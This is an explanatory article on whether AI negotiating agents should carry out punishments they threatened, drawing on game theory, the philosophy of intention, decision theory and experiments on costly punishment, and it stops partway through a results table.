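# Should AI Agents Follow Through on Punishments They Committed to Earlier?

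## What does following through on a punishment mean, and why is it in doubt?

A threat is a statement that the speaker will harm someone, the target, if the target does, or fails to do, a specified thing. Following through means carrying out that harm after the target defies the threat. Whether to do so is in doubt because punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off too, and the threat has already failed to change what the target did. But a target that expects no punishment has no reason to heed the threat. People have long faced this problem in diplomacy, law and business. Firms have now begun to hand purchasing and negotiation to AI agents, so the agents' designers have to decide what an agent does when a threat fails.

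Suppose a manufacturer orders parts from the same supplier every month, and each company has an AI agent handling the contract. (An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.) The buyer's agent tells the seller's agent that the buyer will suspend the next order if this month's delivery is late. Delivering late would gain the seller 4 (in thousands of dollars, say) and cost the buyer 5. Suspending the next order would cost the seller 10 and the buyer 2, because the buyer would have to find parts elsewhere at short notice.

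| Outcome | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery on time | 0 | 0 |
| Late delivery, buyer lets it go | +4 | −5 |
| Late delivery, buyer suspends the next order | −6 | −7 |

This game can be drawn as a tree with two forks. At the first, the seller delivers either on time, which ends the game, or late. If it delivers late, the buyer decides at the second fork whether to suspend the next order or let the matter go. Backward induction means solving such a tree from its last fork to its first. At the last fork, suspending the order would raise the buyer's loss from 5 to 7 without recovering anything, so the buyer prefers not to punish. The seller can work this out too, so at the first fork it expects to gain 4 by delivering late and 0 by delivering on time. It therefore delivers late, as it would have done without the threat.

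The two plans also fit together if the seller plans to deliver on time and the buyer plans to suspend the order after any late delivery. Neither side can then do better by changing its own plan alone. The seller would fall from 0 to −6 by delivering late, and the buyer would gain nothing by changing its plan because the seller is never late. Game theorists call any such pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. This one depends on the buyer suspending the order after a late delivery, but if a delivery were late, the buyer would prefer to let it go. Subgame perfection, a stricter standard that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965, rules the pair out because it requires each side's plan to be the best available from every fork onward, including the forks that nobody expects to reach. Mäler, in the *Award ceremony speech* for the economics prize that Selten shared in 1994, called threats that fail this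 requirement "empty". The only pair of plans that meets it here is the one in which the seller delivers late and the buyer lets it go.

All of this assumes that the seller knows the buyer's payoffs and expects the buyer to act on them, but a real seller will be less sure. Credibility here means the probability *p* that the seller assigns to the buyer's following through. The seller then gets 4 − 10*p* on average from delivering late and 0 from delivering on time, so the threat deters it when *p* exceeds 0.4. This means the threat can work even if the seller thinks punishment is less likely than not. A buyer with a credibility of one half, for example, gets its parts on time and never has to reveal whether it would have punished a late delivery.

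The buyer's interests therefore change over time. Before the delivery date, it gains 5 if the seller believes its threat. Afterwards, it loses 2 by carrying the threat out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) similarly argues that a threatener has no incentive to perform the threatened act, either before or after the event, but does have an incentive to bind himself to perform it, because the threat is effective and its fulfilment is not. He also noticed that once a threat has failed, both parties would like to undo it. In the example, a suspension loses them 12 in total and prevents nothing. Their shared interest in avoiding it affects the seller's estimate of *p*, particularly if the terms of the threat are open to argument, such as over whether a truck that arrives at the gate after closing time counts as late.

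Carrying out the threat would hurt the seller five times as much as the buyer, but that does not make the threat believable. The buyer's choice at the second fork depends only on the buyer's own payoffs, 7 and 5, so the buyer would still prefer to let the matter go if the seller's loss were a hundred times larger. Schelling found the idea that relative harm matters in the game theory of his day, in Luce and Raiffa's formula "This will hurt you more than it hurts me". A threat that would hurt the threatener more can still work if the target believes it. Schelling's example is a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one. The same backward reasoning can also favour the threatener. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), apply it to a stylised Cuban missile crisis in which the United States would rather fight than give way if Soviet ships ran its blockade.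 The Soviet side can foresee this and does not run the blockade.

The supplier example closely resembles a game that economists have tested in the laboratory. In the version in *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), player 1 can share, which gives her 7 and player 2 13, or grab. If she grabs, player 2 either accepts, which leaves 17 for her and 3 for him, or punishes, which leaves both with nothing. If the players care only about money, the only subgame perfect outcome is that player 1 grabs and player 2 accepts, although player 1 would do better to share if she thought the chance of punishment was above 10/17, or about 0.59. The paper distinguishes threats that are messages from threats that are harmful options, available whether or not anybody mentions them. In standard theory the message has no effect, because talk doesn't change the payoffs. The paper's own theory adds anger.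 If player 2 has announced a punishment and expects player 1 to believe it, he is more frustrated when she grabs anyway, and so more willing to give up money to hurt her.

The two-fork tree also leaves out future dealings, and a buyer with many suppliers has a reputation to consider. Apart from reputation, some theorists hold that it can be rational to carry out a plan simply because it was rational to adopt it.

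### Warnings, bluffs and promises

Several kinds of statement sound like the buyer's but work differently. For Schelling, a threat commits the speaker to do something he "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose. If the speaker would want to do the harmful thing anyway, Schelling proposed calling the statement a *warning*. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because she would call them anyway. The buyer's threat would also become a warning if a late delivery showed the seller to be so unreliable that the buyer would save 1 by going elsewhere for the next order. After a late delivery, the buyer would then lose 4 by suspending and 5 by letting it go, so its agent would only be reporting what the buyer is going to do. The seller might still disbelieve the warning, but the buyer could respond with evidence of its true position.

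A threat can become something like a warning if a commitment comes first. A commitment is an earlier step that makes acting otherwise impossible, or worse for whoever made the commitment. If the buyer has already set its ordering system to lock out any late supplier for a month, and cannot reverse the setting in time, then its agent is reporting what will happen if the supplier is late. Schelling observed that, in general, when a speaker binds himself before making a threat, the binding changes the incentives and the threat only informs the other party of the change.

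A bluff is a threat that the speaker doesn't intend to carry out. The buyer in the example is bluffing if it has looked ahead to the second fork and means to let a late delivery pass. A bluffer can also misstate the reasons behind the threat. Schelling mentions pretending that the punishment would do the punisher little harm, or that the punisher is vengeful enough not to care. The seller can't tell a bluff from a sincere threat by its wording, and if the seller gives in, nobody finds out which it was.

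Slantchev defines a promise as a pledge to provide a benefit if the other side does as one wishes. He points out that someone who makes a threat loses something if it fails, while someone who makes a promise loses something if it succeeds. The buyer could offer a bonus of 4.5 for punctual delivery, which is more than the 4 the seller gains from lateness and less than the 5 the buyer would otherwise lose. But the buyer would pay the bonus every time the arrangement worked, whereas a threat that works costs nothing, which is much of the appeal of threats. Promises also have a credibility problem, because once the parts have arrived on time, the buyer would be 4.5 better off keeping the bonus. Courts help with this, and Schelling remarks that a corporation's "right" to be sued is valuable because it is the power to make a promise that others will rely on.

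Every threat includes a promise not to punish compliance. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his *Arms and Influence*, that "One more step and I shoot" deters only together with the assurance that stopping will prevent the shot. If the seller thinks it will lose the next order whatever it does, it expects −10 from delivering on time and −6 from delivering late, so it does better to deliver late. The threat deters the seller only if delivering late, rather than on time, raises its chance of losing the order by more than 0.4. False alarms, in which the buyer's system registers a delay that never happened, make that increase smaller.

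### Deterrence and compellence

The buyer's threat is meant to deter the seller, or stop it from doing something. Schelling coined *compellence* for threats meant to make the target do something or give something up. Suppose the buyer's agent instead demands a discount of 3 on parts already under contract, by Friday, or the seller loses the next order. The arithmetic is similar. The seller should give in if it thinks the chance of suspension is above 0.3, and if Friday passes without a discount, following through leaves the buyer 2 worse off.

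Deterrent and compellent threats differ in practice in their timing and in who has to act. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely while the threatener waits, but a compellent threat needs a deadline. Schelling notes that the deadline is awkward to set, since too little time makes compliance impossible and too much makes it unnecessary. To compel, the threatener often has to start the punishment and continue it until the target complies, so it must be able to bear the punishment for that long. The buyer might suspend orders now and resume them when the discount arrives, at a cost of 2 for each month of waiting. Compellence also gives the target less assurance that complying is safe. A seller that delivers on time each month sees the orders continue, whereas one that has just conceded a discount has little evidence that there won't be a second demand. Compellence is also closer to coercion,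 which gets compliance by threatening to leave the target worse off than it was entitled to be, though a deterrent threat can be coercive too.

### Why AI agents sharpen the question

AI agents already bargain for their principals. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to agree binding terms with suppliers, in volumes no human team could handle. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a smaller trial with a fuller public record, copies of the company's Claude model spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no person intervened or approved a deal once the bargaining had started. Other agents only make purchases. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes a service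 in which a company gives its agent a budget and sets rules for which purchases need a person's approval.

For the problem of failed threats, the most important feature of AI agents is that a designer can settle their disposition before any negotiation begins. Schelling saw that a principal gains bargaining power by sending a human representative whose instructions are hard or impossible to change, provided the other side can see this. Unlike a diplomat, who can telephone home for new instructions, a program can be built with no way to get them. But *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individual users, notes that American agency law requires an agent to act loyally for its principal's benefit. If an agent applies that duty afresh at every step, then after the late delivery it will choose a loss of 5 over a loss of 7. Such an agent can make threats but not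 carry them out, unless loyalty also covers following a policy that the principal chose beforehand.

A written instruction also may not fully determine what an agent does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "specification-execution gap", in which a principal may have committed to fair dealing, but whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent interprets it while running. The same should apply to a commitment to punish. Even when agents follow their instructions, the instructions may have little effect on the outcome. In *Project Deal*, some employees asked for hard bargaining, but their agents got no statistically significant advantage in price or in the chance of a sale. Anthropic did not attribute this to agents ignoring their instructions, and one agent kept up the manner of a down-on-his-luck cowboy throughout, as instructed. However, the market was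 small and friendly, and the trial did not test whether an agent would carry out a threat when doing so would hurt its principal.

Because an AI agent can be copied, one decision about whether to punish can apply to many contracts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, points out that automation extends negotiation to suppliers that a firm could never afford to deal with individually, which multiplies both gains and systematic errors. Suppose the buyer's agent handles a thousand contracts like the one above, and fifty sellers deliver late despite the threat. Punishing all fifty costs the buyer 100 more than letting them all go. But if the practice keeps just twenty-one other sellers punctual who would otherwise have been late, it saves 105, which is more than it costs. A designer choosing for all thousand contracts may therefore reasonably choose differently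 from a manager dealing with one late delivery.

Finally, other parties may sometimes be able to inspect an agent. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems raises the possibility that these systems will be relatively transparent to one another and able to build sophisticated commitment devices. A seller that could read the buyer's code, and verify that it was the code running, would not have to guess at *p*. The agenda also suggests that AI might make credibility harder to establish, because machines lack the signals that evolution gave people, such as visible anger, which tell others that a punishment is coming even if it harms the punisher. Current infrastructure does little to make up for this lack. More than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a protocol through which one company's agent can find another's and negotiate with it.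 *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) points out that the protocol governs how messages travel, not whether their content is strategically sound. Signed credentials can show the seller's agent that the message about the next order came from the buyer, but not that the buyer will suspend the order if the parts are late.

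## Can it be rational to carry out a threat that has already failed?

After a late delivery, the buyer in the supplier example loses 5 by letting the matter go and 7 by suspending the next order. Theorists have defended suspension in several ways. Economists mostly keep the usual rule that an agent should do whatever leaves it best off from now on. They look for a later gain from suspending, or a penalty arranged beforehand for not suspending, that outweighs the extra loss of 2. Some philosophers and decision theorists instead change the rule, so that a plan the agent adopted earlier can give it a reason to accept the loss.

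### Reputation over a fixed number of dealings

The obvious later benefit of punishing a late seller now is that other sellers who see it will deliver on time. In 1978 Selten showed that this reasoning is surprisingly hard to justify when everyone knows how many dealings remain. His example was a chain store with branches in a series of towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the store either shares the market or starts a price war that costs both of them money. Fighting the first few rivals seems worthwhile because it should deter the rest.

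*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) sets out Selten's argument that carrying out a failed threat is not rational. A chain store faces a possible rival in each of several towns, one after another, and threatens each with a price war. In the last town the store has no later rival to deter, so it will share the market, and the rival will open a shop whatever happened before. A price war in the second-last town therefore cannot change what happens in the last, so the store will share there too, and so on back to the first town. Even a rival who had watched the store fight every earlier newcomer would expect it to share the market this time. Selten found the logic sound but the behaviour implausible, and called the mismatch the chain-store paradox. By the same argument, the seller in a twelve-month supply contract would deliver late every month and the buyer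 would never punish it.

The argument works only if the seller is certain that the buyer would rather not punish. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) replaced this certainty with a small doubt. Suppose the seller thinks there is some chance that the buyer is *tough*, meaning it would rather punish than let a late delivery go, perhaps because it has a cheap alternative source of parts. An *ordinary* buyer has the payoffs in the example. Kreps and Wilson's model fits these payoffs, so it can be applied to the supplier contract.

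In the last month an ordinary buyer will not punish, so the seller delivers on time only if it thinks the chance that the buyer is tough is above 0.4. If an ordinary buyer lets a late delivery go in the month before, the seller learns that the buyer is ordinary, because a tough buyer would have punished. The buyer then loses 5 in each of the two months, 10 in total. If the buyer punishes instead, it loses 7 that month, but the seller has more reason to think the buyer is tough and may deliver on time in the last month, which would keep the buyer's total loss at 7.

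An ordinary buyer can't punish every time, though, because then the seller would learn nothing from a punishment. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, it punishes at random, just often enough that a seller who has seen a punishment puts the chance that the buyer is tough at 0.4. If the seller's initial estimate was 0.1, an ordinary buyer punishes one late delivery in six. The overall chance of punishment is then 0.25, with 0.1 from tough buyers and 0.15 from ordinary ones. The seller delivers late because this is below 0.4. If the initial estimate had been above 0.16, the overall chance would have been above 0.4, and the seller would have delivered on time. Each additional month multiplies the initial estimate needed for deterrence by another 0.4.

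| Deliveries left | Seller delivers on time if it puts the chance of a tough buyer above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 0.07% |

A seller who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the buyer isn't ordinary therefore delivers on time while eight or more deliveries remain. While nine or more remain, an ordinary buyer would certainly punish any lapse, since its reputation is worth more than the 2 it would save by not punishing. In Kreps and Wilson's own example, where newcomers have slightly more to gain from entering, the same doubt keeps them out when more than ten stages are left. Even if each newcomer knows that the incumbent is ordinary, the incumbent may still fight to impress the others if each is unsure whether the others know it.

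Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result from a different doubt. The newcomers in their model suspect that the incumbent follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting, without weighing the cost. A seller could easily suspect software of doing this. As the doubt shrinks towards zero, so does the chance of an actual price war, but fear of one can still keep newcomers out.

On this account, following through is rational in the ordinary sense, because the buyer gives up 2 now to protect a larger gain later. But the buyer must care enough about later dealings, and other sellers must be able to see what it did. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary buyer with these payoffs gives way at the first late delivery if it values each month at less than two-sevenths of the month before. Kreps and Wilson concede that they assumed a single lapse destroys a reputation, which makes the reputation more valuable.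 They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any result from such a model by choosing the initial doubt cleverly.

The target may also have a reputation to protect. If the buyer suspects that the seller gains from late delivery even when punished, a seller that doesn't gain can profit by acting as if it does. Kreps and Wilson show that the two sides then fight a war of attrition, each bearing losses month after month and hoping the other is about to give in. A buyer that punishes early is betting that it will outlast the seller, and it may bear the losses from several punishments before it learns that it was wrong.

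### Dealings with no fixed end

Many commercial relationships have no agreed last month, so backward induction has no final period to start from. Punishment can then support cooperation even if everyone knows everyone else's payoffs. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each period, two firms choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other loses 1.

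Suppose the firms plan to cooperate until somebody cheats, then cheat forever. A firm that cheats gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later period. The later losses deter cheating as long as the firm values each period at least a third as much as the one before. The punishment also passes Selten's test of subgame perfection, because a firm that expects the other to cheat would hurt itself by cooperating.

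However, once one firm has cheated, both get 0 in every later round when they could be getting 2. Farrell and Maskin argue that firms able to talk to each other would agree to forgive the cheating and resume cooperating. But a firm that expects to be forgiven has little to fear from cheating, so the ability to renegotiate weakens the deterrent. Farrell and Maskin call a plan *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never leaves the parties in a situation where both would prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. Responding to cheating by cheating forever fails this test, because both firms would prefer to return to cooperating.

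In a better punishment, the offender cooperates for a while and the injured firm cheats. The offender loses 1 per period and the injured firm gets 3, which is more than it gets from normal cooperation, so it has no reason to forgive early. The offender accepts this because refusing would only delay the return to cooperation. If the firms are patient, one such period is enough, since the offender gained 1 by cheating and now gets 3 less than usual. In the prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently patient firms lose nothing by having to rely on punishments like this. The restriction matters more in other games. Two firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit only if neither gets much less than a third of it, and in a variant of stone-paper-scissors no cooperation survives. Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found a faulty step in one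 of the proofs and repaired it under slightly more demanding conditions.

The buyer's suspension is the fragile kind of punishment, because it costs the buyer 2 and both companies would like to cancel it. A discount on the next order would be less fragile, because the buyer has no reason to waive it. If the seller has to grant the discount to keep the business, and the discount is larger than the 4 the seller gains by delivering late, the seller no longer benefits from being late.

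### Changing the later payoffs

When dealings are too few or too private for reputation to matter, the threatener needs a commitment of the kind Schelling described. A commander can burn the bridge behind his troops, so the enemy knows he can't retreat even if he wants to. A negotiator can send a delegate who is rewarded for enforcing the terms and loses nothing by doing so. A government can announce a threat so publicly that backing down would damage its reputation in other disputes.

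A deposit does the same thing with money. Suppose the buyer places 3 with a third party, who keeps it if the buyer doesn't suspend after a late delivery. Leniency now costs the buyer 8 and suspension costs it 7, so the buyer prefers to suspend. But the seller can offer the buyer 2 not to suspend. The buyer would then lose 6 instead of 7, and the seller would still be 2 better off than if it had delivered on time. Such deals are possible because, leaving the deposit aside, suspension costs the two companies together 12 more than leniency does. To rule out all such deals, the deposit has to exceed 12, and the third party must refuse to return any of it.

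A weaker device may be enough to make a threat credible when dealings repeat. Economists had studied how an incumbent firm might build spare capacity so that a price war would be its best response to a newcomer. Kreps and Wilson point out that, over a series of encounters, the spare capacity only has to make a price war possible and perhaps lead newcomers to think one more likely.

Anger can also commit people to a threat, much as a deposit does. Dufwenberg and colleagues use it to explain the power to commit, which they note earlier work on threats took for granted. In their sharing game, a frustrated player 2 will punish if he values each dollar that player 1 loses at more than about 18 cents. An AI agent will have an equivalent of this anger only if its training or its designer supplies one.

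All these devices make following through the better choice when the time comes. They leave open what an agent should do if it has no such device, no future dealings and nobody watching.

### One threat and no future

Philosophers took up this case during the Cold War. A state that had just suffered a nuclear attack might gain nothing by destroying the attacker's cities, yet its readiness to do so might have been its only way to prevent the attack. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka (1987) considered a defender who can probably prevent a terrible offence only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliating would be wrong. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. He also concluded that a fully rational and good person may be unable to form this intention, because nobody can sincerely intend to do what they are sure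 they will have decisive reason not to do. Such a person might therefore have good reason to corrupt themselves by becoming someone who would retaliate.

Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the problem of intention without the moral question. An experimenter who is very good at reading people will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By morning the payment has been settled, so drinking would only make you ill. Kavka concluded that a rational person would not drink. But if you know this about yourself at midnight, you can hardly form the intention.

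David Gauthier disagreed, arguing in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is also rational to carry it out. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) describes this as a challenge to the central dogma that rational agents always maximise their expected utility. Suppose the buyer has only one order to place and can't bluff. If it makes no threat, the seller will deliver late and the buyer will lose 5. If it makes a sincere threat that works with probability *s*, it will lose 7(1 − *s*) on average. Threatening is therefore the better plan when *s* is above 2/7 (about 0.29). On Gauthier's 1984 view, a buyer that threatened on these odds should suspend the order if the threat fails, because suspension is part of the plan that was rational to adopt.

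Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, accepted that making the threat could be rational but denied that this made retaliation rational. He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so you can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. Unfortunately, forming the intention may cause you to retaliate even though you should not. Lewis also considered the objection that forming an intention requires giving yourself a desire to carry it out, and that this desire would make retaliation rational. He replied that if the desire clashes with everything else you want, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

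Gauthier and Lewis disagree about what rationality applies to. Gauthier holds that if a supposedly correct way of reasoning keeps leaving people worse off than another way would, it must be wrong. Lewis would say that some situations reward people for being disposed to act irrationally, which gives them a reason to acquire the disposition but doesn't make the act any more rational. Lewis also thought that the pure case had nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence. A state might deter by pretending to have the intention, by making retaliation automatic, or by leaving its response uncertain. Similarly, a buyer whose threat works as a bluff does not face the paradox.

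Gauthier later gave up part of his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposes comparing what happens if you carry out a commitment with what you would have expected if you had never made it. If the buyer pays the promised 4.5 bonus for punctual delivery, it is 4.5 down, which is better than the 5 it would have lost to a late delivery. Honouring the promise is therefore rational, even though keeping the money would be better still. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass this test, because suspending the order leaves the buyer 7 down, and it would have lost only 5 if it had never made the threat. By the same test, Gauthier still thinks you should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

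He changed his mind because a failed threat brings new information. The buyer believed that threatening was its best course, and it now knows that this was a mistake. One objection is that losing a bet taken at good odds doesn't show that it was a bad bet. Similarly, if the buyer knew all along that the threat might fail, the failure doesn't show that its estimate of the odds was wrong.

Gauthier did allow that carrying out a failed threat can be rational if the threat belongs to a general policy. A firm that retaliates against every competitor who cuts prices may lose money on a particular occasion yet still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. The same reasoning applies to the buyer with a thousand contracts. Each of its fifty suspensions is rational if the policy keeps twenty-one other sellers punctual, but none is if it keeps only nineteen punctual, because the policy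 then costs more than it saves. Gauthier's test also excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, however unlikely they are to fail, because one failure would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain.

Under this test, whether a single suspension is rational depends on what else the policy covers. An agent could bundle one bad threat with many profitable ones and pass. The test also compares a policy only with having no policy, so a policy can pass even if a milder one would have done better.

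Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends a related view, resolute choice. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do later and considers only plans that it expects to carry out, using devices such as deposits to bind itself where it can. A *resolute* agent chooses the best plan and then carries it out because it chose it, so it doesn't need the devices. Gauthier makes a similar point about the toxin. If it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth, then it would be better still to make up your mind to drink it and sleep in your own bed. However, the experimenter in the puzzle can read minds. A seller could see a buyer's deposit but not its resolve, so a resolute buyer may harm itself by carrying out punishments that never deterred anyone.

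### Choosing the whole policy in advance

Some decision theorists have tried to build resolution into the way an agent chooses. In updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent uses its initial beliefs, or *prior*, to choose a policy that specifies what it will do after every possible observation. It then follows that policy even if an observation makes the prescribed act look like a bad choice. In functional decision theory, which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017, an agent treats its decision as the output of a computation. It chooses the output that would lead to the best results, counting every effect of that computation, including its effect on other people's predictions of what the agent will do.

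Whether such agents carry out threats depends on how the target forms its beliefs. Suppose some sellers can work out the buyer's policy and will deliver on time if it is to punish, while the rest always deliver late. Punishing is the better policy if the first group makes up more than 2/7 of sellers, by the same calculation as for Gauthier's 1984 buyer. An updateless buyer whose prior puts the share above 2/7 would suspend the order even when it knows that this seller always delivers late. But if sellers base their expectations only on what buyers generally do, this buyer's policy cannot influence them, and a follower of either theory would not punish late deliveries.

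The same reasoning can lead a target to ignore threats. Gauthier had already suggested that a policy of resistance might be the rational response to would-be threateners. The buyer demands a discount of 3 and threatens to suspend an order worth 10 to the seller. Suppose every buyer would make this demand of a seller known to give in, but only a fraction *r* would make it of a seller known to refuse, and would then carry out the threat. Giving in costs the seller 3 per buyer and refusing costs it 10*r* on average, so it should refuse if *r* is below 0.3. An agent that reasons this way can therefore make threats and also ignore those of others.

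Two such agents can both lose when they meet. The buyer may have decided to punish every late delivery because it expected enough sellers to respond. The seller may have decided to ignore such threats because it expected fewer than four buyers in ten to punish regardless. Each policy was the best available given its owner's prior, but together they produce a late delivery and a suspended order, with losses of 7 and 6. Neither agent will change course when it learns what the other is like, because each chose its policy to ignore that information. They may also end up in a commitment race if each hopes to settle its policy before the other does.

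The main objection to these theories is that their results depend so heavily on the agent's prior. An agent that commits early may know little about the agents it will meet, and committing makes its errors permanent. It could choose a policy that lets it learn before committing, but its prior would also determine how much learning seemed safe. Under one proposed remedy, both agents first look for an outcome that each considers fair, and they limit what the other can gain only if they fail to find one. This works when their ideas of fairness are compatible. They also need to agree on which demands count as threats, since a seller that refused every conditional offer could hardly do business.

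### Choosing a disposition for an agent

A designer has an easier task than Kavka's defender, who has to form an intention that he may find impossible to form. The designer can write a rule into an agent and never has to carry it out personally. Lewis and Gauthier, as of 1984, would both accept that building a punishing agent can be rational if its threats are likely enough to work. They would disagree only about how to describe what the agent does later. That disagreement matters in practice if the principal can override the agent. On Lewis's view, the principal should do so once a threat has failed and punishing would do no good, but a target that expects this will not be much deterred. On Gauthier's later view, the principal should leave the agent alone as long as the policy as a whole is still beneficial, but should never have given it a threat whose failure could do more harm than the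 policy does good.

For repeated dealings, a designer doesn't have to settle the philosophical question. An agent that counts the effect on later contracts will punish only when the benefit to its reputation outweighs the loss from punishing. Deterrence depends on targets being able to see the agent's record, and the designer should expect it to weaken towards the end of a fixed contract. Farrell and Maskin's argument also supports penalties that compensate the buyer over penalties that hurt both sides, particularly if the two agents can talk after a violation. If the designer uses a deposit instead, it should be large enough to deter violations even if the agents settle privately, which in the supplier example means more than 12.

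An updateless design relies mostly on estimates made before the agent meets anyone. With the example's payoffs, a designer who believes that half of all sellers will respond to a punishing policy should build an agent that punishes. If the true share is one in five, that agent loses an average of 5.6 per contract, compared with 5 for an agent that never punishes. Every copy of the agent will keep losing the extra 0.6 per contract on average unless the designer has allowed it to revise the estimate.

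## When do people carry out costly punishments, and does it pay?

Economists have run experiments on costly punishment since the early 1980s, mostly with students playing for small sums of real money. Designers can use the results to predict how people will treat an AI agent that wrongs them. The experiments also show how punishers fare, which can help designers decide whether to build an agent that punishes.

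### Punishment without a threat

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and a second player, the responder, either accepts the split or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, just as the buyer in the supplier example would let a late delivery go. Most proposers offer 40 or 50 per cent, and responders reject offers below a fifth of the sum about half the time. Someone who rejects 20 out of 100 gives up 20 to take 80 away from the proposer. A wish to look good to the experimenter doesn't explain this behaviour, because Fehr and Gächter (1998) point to experiments in which people returned kindness or hostility at their own expense even though the experimenter couldn't see who had chosen what.

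In a public goods game, a group faces a similar choice. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play in groups of four. Each period, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but left its contributor 0.6 worse off. In half of the periods, players then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to give them punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that period. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and later points cost more, so ten points cost 30 tokens in total.

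Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The fourth earns 44 tokens, 12 more than if she had also contributed everything. If each of the others spends one token to punish her, she loses 13.2 tokens and would have done better to contribute. But punishing costs each of them a token, so backward induction predicts that nobody will punish and nobody will contribute, whereas the actual players behaved quite differently.

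| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that changed every period | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| The same, last period only | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Groups that stayed together | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| The same, last period only | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Punishing in the last period can't influence anyone's later choices. Even so, 82.5 per cent of players in the lasting groups contributed everything in that period when punishment was possible, while 53 per cent of the same players contributed nothing when it wasn't. Players also punished larger shortfalls more heavily. In the lasting groups, someone who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove about two-thirds of their earnings.

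In a lasting group, a punisher could benefit if the target contributed more later. In the changing groups, a player had less than a 0.05 per cent chance of meeting the same three people in the next period, so any benefit went to strangers. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, removed even that small chance by ensuring that no two players met twice. They also fixed the price of punishment, so each unit of money a player spent took three from the target. Contributions again rose with punishment and collapsed without it. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders, who benefit from the project without contributing.

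Most people seem to punish sometimes, but they don't spend much on it. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes a six-period game in which 75 per cent of players punished at least once. Over the whole game, they spent an average of 7 money units on punishment and contributed 78. According to *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, people inclined to free ride punished low contributors about as much as people inclined to cooperate did.

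Many wrongs also go unpunished. In a trust game, one player hands points to a partner, the points triple, and the partner decides how many to return. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, 44 per cent of players paid to punish a partner who had returned only a fifth of the tripled points, but 12 per cent also punished a partner who had returned half. Returning a fifth instead of half therefore raised the chance of punishment by 32 percentage points. If the seller in the supplier example expected buyers to punish at about these rates, that difference would be too small to make it deliver on time, since it needs a 40 per cent chance of punishment to be deterred. The 44 per cent rate would be enough if buyers did not also punish some sellers who delivered on time.

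Expected punishment can deter people even if they don't see any. Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak ran a public goods game in which players learned only at the end of the session how much others had punished them. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* notes that hiding this information did not significantly change how much people punished. Players also kept contributing, presumably because they correctly expected to be punished if they didn't.

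### Threats that people announce

Players in these games knew that punishment was possible but could not threaten it. Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2013), in *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments*, added threats to a similar game. In their experiment, 200 students at the University of Rennes played in groups of four for 20 periods. Before contributing, each player stated how many punishment points, from 0 to 10, they would give someone who contributed nothing, one token, two tokens and so on up to 20. The other players saw the total of these threats and knew they were not binding. In the main version, each point cost the punisher one token and the target two.

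On average, players threatened 7.3 punishment points for someone who contributed nothing, and about half of their threats included punishment for contributing 19 out of 20 tokens. They then punished much less than they had threatened. A player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the group's average was threatened with 8.03 points on average but received 3.92. Over the 20 periods, threats grew harsher while actual punishment became milder. Even so, players who threatened more also punished more, so a player's threats gave some indication of how much they would punish.

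| | Contribution | Earnings before punishment | Earnings after punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, no threats | 16.05 | 29.63 | 25.84 |
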